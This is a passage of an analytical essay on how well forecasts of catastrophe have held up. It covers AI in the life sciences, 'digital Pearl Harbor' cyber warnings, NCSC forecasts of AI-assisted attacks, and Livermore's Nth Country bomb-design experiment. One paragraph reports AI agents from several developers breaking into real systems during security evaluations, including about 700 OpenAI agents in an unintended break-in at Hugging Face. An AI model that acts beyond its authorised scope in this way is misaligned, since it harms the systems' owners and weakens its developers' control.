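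The committee's search for bottlenecks is easier to check than the commission's forecast, because anyone can look later to see whether a named obstacle is still there. For most of the capabilities, the committee named the obstacle and the developments that would remove it. It marked the developments that commercial demand was likely to bring about anyway. Commerce is less likely to remove other obstacles, such as the problem of mass delivery in genetic targeting. The committee said it was impossible to predict exactly when the developments would come, and called its ranking a snapshot in time.

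### What the 2025 study said AI could do

In March 2025 the National Academies applied this approach to AI in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The report covers biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, for example to predict the shapes of proteins. The committee excluded general chatbots and only briefly discussed AI agents that might reduce an attacker's need for tacit knowledge. Its findings are therefore of little use in judging whether a chatbot can help a novice, which is what most uplift studies measure.

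The committee looked at three tasks of increasing difficulty:

- Current tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but the harm would probably stay local.
- They might be able to model particular features linked to how severe a disease is, but poor data and the complexity of living things limited their use for modifying existing pathogens.
- No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data set that could train one to do so.

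In every case, somebody would still have to make the design and test it in a wet lab. The National Academies judged that the design tools did not remove this bottleneck, although better automated laboratories might. One committee member described the truth about AI and biology as "neither so dire nor so utopian" in a piece for The Connected Ideas Project.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, still describes the need to make and test a design as a limit on what the design alone can do. It also reports continuing disagreement about how capable AI is in biology. The White House also targeted the production stage in its policy of 5 November 2026, which requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the order.

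### Was the panel complacent?

The statement about viruses aged faster. In September 2025 researchers reported viruses with AI-generated genomes that infect only bacteria and are more than 90% similar to known ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*

The committee's formal conclusion covers only agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, so viruses that are harmless to people do not contradict it. Its broader statement, that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, is harder to defend as a description of late 2025. A virus so similar to known ones arguably does not count as designed from scratch. But anyone who took the statement to mean that AI-designed viruses were a distant prospect would have been proved wrong within six months.

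The committee chose the word "currently" deliberately. It was still hearing from outside scientists in October 2024, so its picture of the technology was almost a year old when the new viruses appeared, and it made no promise about how long its findings would hold. The statement was sound on the evidence the committee had. It was not complacent, because it described existing tools and did not forecast what later ones could do. But it is no longer a sound description of today's tools, and should not be quoted as one.

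The committee could have roughly estimated how soon its findings might expire, which would have helped officials, who plan years ahead and easily take "cannot" to mean "will not soon". Instead, it offered an "if-then" strategy, under which agencies would keep watching for particular developments and respond when they occurred. For example, if an AI model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, agencies were to assess the risk of weapons. The viruses of September 2025 came close enough to this description to justify such an assessment, whether or not the process yet counts as predictable.

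Agencies that follow this strategy could get their warning late if they watch mainly for the availability of good data, which the committee treated as the leading sign that a new capability was coming. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that it is unclear how training data translate into what a model can do. She also did not know whether the full ability to design viruses would follow the first signs of it in six months, a year or longer.

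## Cyber doomsday claims

Cyberattacks happen every day, whereas forecasters of bioterrorism had only a handful of attempts to learn from. The dispute is over whether an attack through computer networks could cripple a whole country. Officials and experts have warned of such an attack since about 1990, often comparing it to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

### From the keyboard to Pearl Harbor

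An early and much-quoted version of the claim appeared in *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies. The committee warned that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". It knew of no successful systematic attempt to subvert a critical computer system, but it attributed this to luck and thought the luck would soon run out.

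Just before its famous line about a terrorist with a keyboard, the committee wrote that a modern thief can steal more with a computer than with a gun. It also worried about poor design and accidents, and expected the abuses then making news to become more common and more disruptive. People remembered the line about the terrorist, although later events bore out the less dramatic forecast.

*Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk* (Sommer and Brown, 2011) traces the phrase "Digital Pearl Harbor" to Jim Bidzos of the security company RSA, who used it in 1991. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects many later examples. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted an unnamed former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. After a wave of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, the speaker of the Estonian parliament compared them to a nuclear explosion.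 A scientist at the NATO cyber defence centre in Estonia later judged the attacks' immediate effects minimal or non-existent.

Some of the evidence was better. *Cyberterrorism* (Weimann, 2004) describes a 1997 exercise in which 35 hackers working for the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, got into dozens of critical Pentagon computer systems. Officials concluded that outsiders could invade the country's privately run power and telephone networks in the same way. The exercise did not test this, because the team had permission to enter only Pentagon networks.

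Other evidence turned out to be false or was never confirmed. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how an FBI magazine sent to 55,000 law enforcement professionals reported an April Fool's joke about hackers as fact. The Washington Post reported that a twelve-year-old had come close to opening the floodgates of an Arizona dam, but according to Weimann, investigators found that the boy could not have gained control of the dam. In December 2001 a terrorism researcher announced that Iraq had built a network of more than a hundred websites to attack American companies, but no evidence of the network had appeared by the time Weimann wrote.

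Many professionals nevertheless expected a large attack soon. In Computer Economics' *Expectations About Cyberattacks* (2002), 69.6% of respondents expected terrorists to launch large-scale cyberattacks in less than two years. Weimann had still found no recorded case of cyberterrorism by the end of 2004, so the majority's forecast was overblown. UPI's *Cyber-experts Worry About Attack* (2005) reported a survey of corporate security chiefs, which defined a digital Pearl Harbor as an attack that would plunge America into chaos. Forty-five per cent expected one eventually, but only 13% expected one within a year. The stricter definition may explain part of the difference between the two surveys.

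US Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta gave the best-known version of this warning in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012). He told business leaders in New York that attackers could cause a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property, kill people and paralyse the nation, and he called the time "a pre-9/11 moment". The past attacks he described were much smaller. Some banks' websites had slowed down or failed, intruders had reached the control systems of American infrastructure, and a virus had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, which kept producing oil.

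Panetta also said that the most destructive scenarios would combine several cyberattacks with a physical attack, a condition that the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" leaves out. He wanted Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, and called for basic security standards at power plants, water works and pipelines, and for companies to share information about threats. These measures would also have helped against ordinary criminals and spies, so the case for them, like the case for the inspections the British Medical Association campaigned for, did not depend on a catastrophe.

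### One war game, two headlines

In July 2002, ten years before Panetta's speech, the US Naval War College and the research firm Gartner held a war game called "Digital Pearl Harbor" in Newport, Rhode Island, to work out what such an attack would take. Harrington (2003) reports in *Experts* that about 100 specialists from industry and government took part, and 20 of them played the terrorists. Separate teams planned attacks on four sectors: telecommunications, the Internet, electric power and finance. The organisers assumed that the attackers had five years to prepare and $200 million to spend, and a panel of experts vetted the methods.

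Route Fifty's *War college calls a digital Pearl Harbor doable* reported the result as a warning. French Caldwell, a vice president of Gartner, said "a digital terrorist event" would be possible. Craig Koerner, who taught war gaming at the college, called the scenario "too plausible for comfort". The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* described the same game as a failure. It reported that Koerner thought local attacks were possible but a lasting, nationwide disaster was virtually impossible.

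These two reports are consistent. The players thought that a rich and patient group could disrupt parts of the economy for a time. The telecommunications team thought it could disable parts of the network for days, weeks or even months. The power team thought a large metropolitan area was a feasible target but the whole national grid was not. The Internet team expected its attack to be fairly easy to start but hard to sustain. "Doable" fairly described local and temporary disruption, but the headline applied it to a digital Pearl Harbor, which most readers would have taken to mean a national disaster.

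Even Gartner's staff described the game differently. According to IT World Canada, Caldwell told a Sydney audience a few months later that the exercise had proved a cyberattack feasible. Richard Hunter, another Gartner vice president, said in 2003 that the idea of the United States collapsing "with one keystroke" was false and "intended to frighten children". William Jackson's *A digital Pearl Harbor might not be so easy* took a middle position, arguing that a large attack was possible but neither cheap nor easy, and that the game had discredited the myth of the lone hacker who shuts down the power grid.

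The story changed further as other writers repeated it. In 2004 Weimann wrote that the hackers had "failed to crash the Internet" but had caused serious sporadic damage. This makes the game sound like a real attack that defenders survived, although the players had only devised scenarios. Experts' opinions about what they could do are useful evidence of capability, but weaker evidence than a trial in which people attempt the task.

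The conclusion also depended heavily on the assumptions. The Register doubted that a group of the necessary size could keep its plans secret for five years, especially if it had to recruit insiders. David Fraley, who led the telecommunications team, thought that causing even a brief collapse of the telephone network might take 200 people. If each of them independently had only a 1% chance of giving the plot away during the five years, the chance that nobody did so would be 0.99^200, or about 13%.

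Koerner argued that states were not the only ones who could afford the $200 million attack. That is true, but a terrorist group with that much money would have had other options. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. On those figures, the digital attack would have cost at least 400 times as much and probably killed far fewer people.

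A real attack soon divided people in the same way. In October 2002 somebody targeted the thirteen central servers that help computers find addresses on the Internet, and knocked more than half of them offline for about an hour. Caldwell thought the attack was strategically significant because the game had suggested that serious attackers would need test runs. Sceptics pointed out that ordinary users had noticed nothing.

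Fraley's later forecast was more modest than the headlines about the game. In LinuxSecurity's *Gartner Forecasts Greater Potential For Cyberattacks*, he predicted that nations would be able to conduct cyberwarfare by 2005, but added that the world was "not going to hell in a hand basket". Events supported him reasonably well. By 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, though at one carefully chosen site.

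### Why the sceptics doubted it

In *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, James Lewis (2002) argued that most of the warnings wrongly assumed services were as vulnerable as the computer networks they used. He agreed that many networks were easy to attack. But the United States had more than 54,000 separate water systems and over 3,000 electricity providers, which used many different technologies. An attacker would have to disrupt many of them at once, and for a long time, to harm the country as a whole.

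Lewis also compared cyberattacks with ordinary failures. Storms, heat waves, falling trees and faulty equipment regularly cut off power, but as of 2002 hackers had never done so. In a normal month, American airlines delayed or cancelled 15,000 to 20,000 flights. He proposed counting a cyberattack as a threat to national security only if it did more damage than the disruptions every economy already copes with. This is a sensible but demanding test for claims of national paralysis, and an attack too small to meet it can still ruin a company.

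Lewis compared cyberattacks with the bombing of Germany in the Second World War. Early theorists of air power had expected bombing to paralyse an industrial society quickly. Instead, German production rose for two years during the bombing, and the American survey of the campaign found that no single attack had permanently stopped an essential industry. The attackers had to keep returning. Lewis thought repeated attacks would be even harder with computers, because the victim of a cyberattack usually closes the weakness the attacker used, and the attacker must find a new one.

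Lawson assumed for the sake of argument that a cyberattack could destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, and looked for evidence that social or economic collapse would follow. He found that people in disasters seldom panic and usually help one another. When a blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003, New York residents directed traffic themselves. Estimates of the blackout's economic cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

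This evidence counts strongly against forecasts of social collapse, but a society can stay calm and orderly while some of its sick and elderly members die, and sceptics sometimes understated the deaths. Lawson wrote that few if any deaths were attributed to the blackout, though he noted one report of up to eleven. Lewis wrote in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that nobody had died. But in *Lights Out* (2012), the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the usual number and estimated that it had caused about 90 extra deaths.

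Sommer, a computer security specialist at the London School of Economics, and Brown, of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote their study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD was examining "global shocks", such as pandemics and the banking crisis of 2007, in which damage spreads between systems and countries until national governments can no longer cope alone. Sommer and Brown concluded that very few single cyber events could cause such a shock. They gave two possible exceptions, a successful attack on one of the Internet's basic technical protocols and a very large solar flare.

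They expected most other incidents to be local and short. They also thought a war fought only with computers was unlikely, because the effects of cyberweapons are hard to predict and may hurt the attacker's own side, and a country at war has no reason to use only one kind of weapon. But they predicted that cyberweapons would soon be used everywhere, and warned that several events at once might set off a chain of failures that no single event could.

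In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke accused the pessimists of treating what could happen as likely to happen. Many possible harmful acts never occur because the people able to commit them would gain nothing. Of the terms in the formula for expected harm, the pessimists had estimated the chance of success and the damage but had given little thought to the number of attempts.

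Gartzke saw two main difficulties for a government that wanted to use cyberattacks for political ends. If it threatened an attack, it might have to reveal a weakness in its opponent's systems to be believed, and the opponent could then repair that weakness. It could attack instead, but computers recover, so it would gain a lasting advantage only if it followed up with soldiers or other means. Gartzke concluded that cyberwar would mostly help states that were already strong, rather than terrorists or weak challengers.

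This argument has limits too. It deals with attackers who want political concessions or a shift in power. Criminals want money, and some attackers may simply want to do damage. The argument also assumes that governments can foresee what their weapons will do.

### Ukraine, NotPetya and the war

Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine since 2015 are the best available test of these arguments, because a capable state had strong motives and, from 2022, little reason for restraint. Governments and affected companies have published figures for the main incidents.

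| Attack | Effect | Duration or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv's electricity supply, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive software spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide | More than $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of Internet users in Ukraine and the rest of Europe lost service | Weeks for some users |
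| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile phone customers lost service | Several days; about $95 million in lost revenue |

The two power cuts proved that hackers can cause blackouts, which none had done when Lewis wrote. They also ended within hours, as he had expected. NotPetya was far more serious. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug company Merck lost several times that. Its total damage roughly equalled the highest estimate for the accidental blackout of 2003 and was less than half of the $25 billion that Lewis gives for Hurricane Andrew in 1992. NotPetya's damage came to roughly 0.01% of world economic output in the year of the attack, so it was not a global shock in the OECD's sense.

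However, one of Lewis's predictions was complacent, and NotPetya refuted it. He had written that the risks of using cyberweapons against an opponent's economy were probably too great for any country to contemplate, but the American and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Sommer and Brown were right that such a weapon could hurt the attacker's own side, since NotPetya also hit Russian companies, but this danger did not deter the attack.

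The full-scale invasion of 2022 went largely as Gartzke's argument implied. The attack on Viasat came about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, apparently to support their advance by disrupting Ukrainian communications. The World Bank and its partners put the direct physical damage to Ukraine by the end of 2024 at $176 billion, nearly all of it from conventional weapons. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) concluded that cyberattacks had disrupted power and communications but had not led to the systemic collapse some people feared.

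Ukraine is only one case, and it was unusually well prepared. It had years of practice defending against Russian hackers and received help from Western governments and technology companies. A similar campaign might do more damage to a country with neither. Lewis had acknowledged that small countries with fewer spare systems might be more vulnerable than the United States.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world within hours, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. This mistake by one supplier had a wider immediate reach than most attacks have had. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days, which supports the sceptics' argument about resilience. But the incident also showed that thousands of organisations can depend on the same product, so counting separate systems, as Lewis did, can exaggerate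 how much protection their variety offers.

The forecasts of national paralysis and social collapse were overblown when they named a deadline or called the danger imminent. Panetta said only that a cyber Pearl Harbor could happen, and that claim remains undecided. The sceptics were right about how quickly countries recover and about the importance of physical force, but some were too confident about what governments would refuse to do.

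### Losses without a catastrophe

Lewis ended his 2002 paper by warning that observers might underestimate the risks of espionage and cybercrime. He thought spying through computer networks would harm national security more than attacks on infrastructure would, and he said the most serious business losses came from theft of company secrets. But these dangers got much less space than the catastrophe he was arguing against, both in his paper and in much of the debate.

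The losses since then have been large. People reported losing $16.6 billion to Internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. One attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer cost more than £300 million, according to an estimate cited by the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). An attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped the carmaker's production for weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion. The cost of espionage is harder to estimate. In 2015 the US government announced that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office, many of them from background checks for security clearances.

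Suppose a cyber catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, which is less than the losses from internet crime reported to the FBI in 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the FBI's includes many ordinary frauds that took place online, and many victims never report their losses. But a government that prepared only for the catastrophe would neglect steady losses of at least similar size.

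All such figures need careful reading. Sommer and Brown noted that counting every blocked virus would show constant attacks even on small systems, while counting only cases that ended in a criminal conviction would show almost none. Cost estimates may include new security equipment that the victim should have bought anyway. Lewis gave the example of an online bookshop that loses sales during an attack, which hardly affects the economy if customers buy the same books elsewhere.

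The sceptics' claim that cyberattacks do not kill has also become harder to defend. Lewis wrote in 2020 that nobody had ever died from one. In June 2025 a London hospital trust said that a patient had died during the disruption caused by a 2024 attack on a pathology company, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors. One death is far from a cyber Pearl Harbor, but the attackers were criminals seeking money, and Gartzke's argument about political motives gives no reason to expect such criminals to stop.

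### Forecasting what AI would do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made some of the most specific official forecasts about AI and cyberattacks. In January 2024 it said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It rated AI's likely benefit separately for highly capable states, for less capable states and organised criminals, and for unskilled attackers. It expected unskilled attackers to gain most in deceiving people, though from a low starting point. It thought only the best-resourced groups would be able to use AI for the most sophisticated operations, and that they were unlikely to do so before 2025.

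These ratings were expert judgements. The NCSC did not use a control group to measure "uplift", and experiments on AI help with cyber tasks measure something narrower. But the NCSC's probability words have fixed meanings. British intelligence assessments use "almost certain" for a chance of about 95% or more, "highly likely" for about 80–90% and "unlikely" for about 25–35%. This makes the forecasts easier to score than a warning that something "could" happen.

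In a second assessment, published in May 2025, the NCSC looked ahead to 2027 and predicted that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses, leading to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. It judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because they would still require skilled people.

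### The record of 2026

National Technology's *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC* reports that the Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks on Britain in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The increase agrees with the forecast of January 2024, but the figures do not show how many of the additional attacks were due to AI. The forecast was also fairly safe, because serious attacks had already been increasing for years.

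AI's ability to find software flaws became obvious in 2026, before it had any clear effect on attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months rather than years. On 22 September the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His evidence, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), included more than a thousand weaknesses fixed in one month in Linux, an operating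 system that runs much of the Internet.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the change to greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. This closely matches the NCSC's forecast of May 2025. However, the agency gave no figure for the rise, and total attacks may have risen by less, since some attackers may only have switched to AI tools.

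*Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article of November 2026, reported that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that rate October would have brought about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. Investigators thought that many of the breaches involved AI. But many companies can report the same break-in at a shared supplier, so the number of reports may have grown faster than the number of attacks.

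The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, came closest to a doomsday scenario that autumn. Researchers had used AI models to examine its code, and on 21 October PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. The episode supports the NCSC's view that finding flaws would be AI's most significant contribution. It also shows that the consequences depend on who finds the flaw first and how quickly people install the fix.

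On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. An attempted attack on a power company is evidence of intent and some capability, but a blackout would be much stronger evidence. Attempts on infrastructure were also common without AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed states were behind about three-quarters of them.

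The forecast about automation has held up worst. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in one of these break-ins, which OpenAI had not intended, at the AI platform Hugging Face. The NCSC could reply that these cases do not meet its definition, since people directed the Chinese campaign and Martin reports that the models in the evaluations mostly got in by basic means. Even if they did, an event rated "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

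| Forecast | Period | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | To January 2026 | Serious attacks rose; AI's part undecided |
| NCSC, May 2025: more attacks on systems without security fixes | By 2027 | Borne out |
| NCSC, May 2025: AI's most significant effect will be on finding and exploiting flaws | To 2027 | Borne out so far |
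| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | Before 2027 | Undecided, but looks complacent |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: AI will transform cyberattacks and defence | Months | Undecided; flaws and attacks are both increasing |

The NCSC did better than the forecasters of a digital Pearl Harbor partly because it predicted an increase in attacks that were already happening. Its judgements were also more detailed, and the detail about known weaknesses was useful because it gave organisations a reason to install security fixes before the attacks increased.

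The NCSC's newest forecasts are bolder. *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The campaigns in the FBI's warning may already count as such attacks if the forecast is read loosely, but a strict reading would require a successful attack that cut off an essential service. The forecast would be much more informative if it specified how many people would lose the service and for how long. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the agency's projections to 2028. In early December the agency added *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

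AI weakens some of the sceptics' old arguments more than others. The war game's attackers needed many skilled people who could keep a secret, and AI agents could replace some of them. Lewis argued that an attacker would have to keep finding new weaknesses. AI speeds up that search, but it also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. AI does less to weaken Gartzke's argument about motives. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to help them pursue it faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Lawson's evidence about how people behave in a blackout applies whatever the cause.

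## The Nth Country Experiment

The players in the 2002 war game on a "digital Pearl Harbor" only described what they thought they could do. In 1964 a US nuclear weapons laboratory had run a more direct test by asking young physicists with no background in weapons to design a nuclear bomb from public sources.

The laboratory was in Livermore, California, and its staff later led the tests of the hafnium claims. Four countries had nuclear weapons in early 1964, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, recalls President Kennedy's warning that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The danger depended partly on whether a country could design a weapon without American secrets. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot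 Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, wrote that nobody had investigated the minimum conditions very thoroughly.

### The physicists and the rules

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work in the spring of 1964, the year they both received their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" explosive force. The laboratory never quantified that force and said only that a few such weapons should give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

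The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but the physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after more than two and a half years of mostly part-time work. The total effort came to about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other paperwork.

The physicists could use any unclassified publication they could find, but nothing classified. They still needed security clearances, because American law treated whatever they worked out about nuclear weapons as secret from the start.

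The physicists requested experiments and calculations in writing, and laboratory staff sent back the results. Any experiments the staff carried out had to rely on openly available information and techniques. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that an intermediary passed the requests to anonymous bomb designers. The committee overseeing the project also communicated with the physicists only in writing, because a reaction such as a raised eyebrow could have given them a hint.

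The staff answered only what the physicists asked. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's summary report, compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

### Did the design work?

In April 1967 the laboratory told the physicists to assume that their device had been tested, and gave them the results. The committee held a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". China had become the fifth nuclear power with its first bomb test in October 1964, so the imaginary country was the sixth.

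The best-known verdict comes from Dobson's memory. Decades later, he told journalists that Frank had said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Dobson recalled that the physicists learned this only after their last briefing at Livermore, in 1968. This is hard to reconcile with the 1969 report, which says they received test results in April 1967, unless those results omitted the explosive yield.

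Two evaluators at the laboratory, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less impressed. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, collected the few sentences of their critique that the censors had left in. The laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and the evaluators thought confidence in the predicted force of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suspected that the device would have produced a few kilotons at most, although he called this a hunch. The Hiroshima bomb produced about 15 kilotons, and Frank's phrase is loose enough to cover an explosion a third that size, so Frank and Wellerstein may disagree less than it seems.

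Wellerstein also argued that nothing in the summary report showed that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, later published documents that weaken this argument. Frank told officials at the briefings that the experiment had been successful, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". The notice is weak evidence, because its writer was repeating what he had heard at an earlier briefing. Frank's statement is better evidence, though he was judging his own laboratory's project. The verdict that the design would work is probably sound, but outsiders can't check it while the government keeps most of the evaluation secret.

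### What one success can show

The experiment resembled later uplift studies. A panel of weapons designers could only have guessed how far outsiders would get, and designers find it hard to imagine lacking their own knowledge. Livermore instead had people who lacked that knowledge attempt a complete design, which is a much harder test than answering questions about weapons.

One success refutes the claim that no small team could design a weapon without secret information, but it is much weaker evidence of how many teams could. The three physicists worked together, so the laboratory had only one result. If only one such team in twenty were capable of the task, the first team to try would still have a 5% chance of succeeding.

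A failure would have been even harder to interpret. If half of all such teams could succeed, the laboratory would have had a 50% chance of picking one that couldn't, and officials might have concluded that secrecy was protecting them. Someone at the briefings asked what the laboratory would have done if the experiment had failed, a question worth asking before such an experiment begins.

The experiment also had no control group, unlike the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices. Without a second team working with different resources, nobody can say how much of the success came from the public literature and how much from the physicists' talent or the laboratory's help.

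The three physicists were very talented. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Selden later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Dobson had written his doctorate on nuclear physics, although the summary line of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003) describes the three as having "no nuclear knowledge". They were realistic stand-ins for the scientists a determined government might hire, but much less realistic ones for a typical terrorist group.

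The laboratory's help is harder to assess because it could have distorted the result in either direction. A real experiment can fail for mundane reasons and take months to repeat, while the physicists got their answers from experienced staff. They also received results calculated on computers that few small countries could have matched in the 1960s. This advantage has since disappeared. Wellerstein said in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* that any modern desktop computer would far outperform those machines.

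On the other hand, colleagues in a real weapons programme would have warned the physicists about their mistakes. Frank acknowledged that the rule against volunteering information might hinder them, and the physicists thought a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions. Unlike the Livermore staff, an AI chatbot often offers information the user did not think to request. It could therefore provide uplift even if every fact in its answers were already public.

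The physicists also worked inside a weapons laboratory for more than two years and might have picked up hints there despite the precautions. Their report listed possible security leaks they noticed in the laboratory and in the open literature. The censors removed the details, so outsiders can't judge whether any of the leaks mattered.

A small experiment can be informative if the researchers record how people reached their results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot study too small for statistically significant results, argues that future studies should concentrate on how AI helps. Livermore kept such a record, compiling all the questions and answers between the physicists and the committee in a separate volume that could show where the team got stuck and how it recovered. Wellerstein would like to know whether the physicists followed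 the same path as the designers of the first bombs, but the redactions hide this too.

### From paper to a weapon

The experiment covered only part of a weapons programme.

| Stage | How the experiment dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the nuclear material | Left out |
| Designing the weapon | The physicists did this |
| Experiments and calculations | The physicists requested them; laboratory staff supplied the results |
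| Engineering and manufacture | Left out |
| Testing the weapon | The laboratory supplied hypothetical results |

Livermore left out the material and the manufacturing to concentrate on design. Dobson and colleagues called production of the material the "first major technical problem" and design the second. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to study one stage, but it means the result is not an estimate of how easily a country could get a bomb.

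The experiment took two or three people, working mostly part-time, to produce a design, but it left out production of the fissile material. That was the major expense, according to an appendix to the laboratory's summary report. The estimated costs there were typically $60 million for the necessary plant and about $10 million a year to run it with a staff of several hundred.

A country with a design would also have to know whether to trust it. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test. Wellerstein replies that American and Soviet designers gained confidence in their weapons from thousands of nuclear explosions, which they used to correct their equations. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that tacit knowledge is so important to nuclear weapons that if designers stopped work and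 trained no successors, the weapons would in a sense have been "uninvented", and a later generation would partly have to invent them again.

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a weapon without experienced designers to teach them, which is awkward for this view. But they reinvented a good deal, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, and the laboratory's staff supplied practical skill whenever they carried out an experiment. The Nth Country Experiment therefore counts against the idea that nobody can design a weapon on paper without tacit knowledge, but it can't show whether the same people could have built one.

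Libya later provided a rough test of what a country can do with a design on paper. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in 2004 that Libya had received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya had also bought equipment for producing nuclear material. In a later report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the agency concluded that Libya's capabilities were not suited to designing or making weapon components, and it found no sign of work on a weapon. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) judged the country to be years away from a bomb. Libya gave up its programme, so nobody knows how long it would have taken, but having the documents had not brought it close.

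### What secrecy could protect

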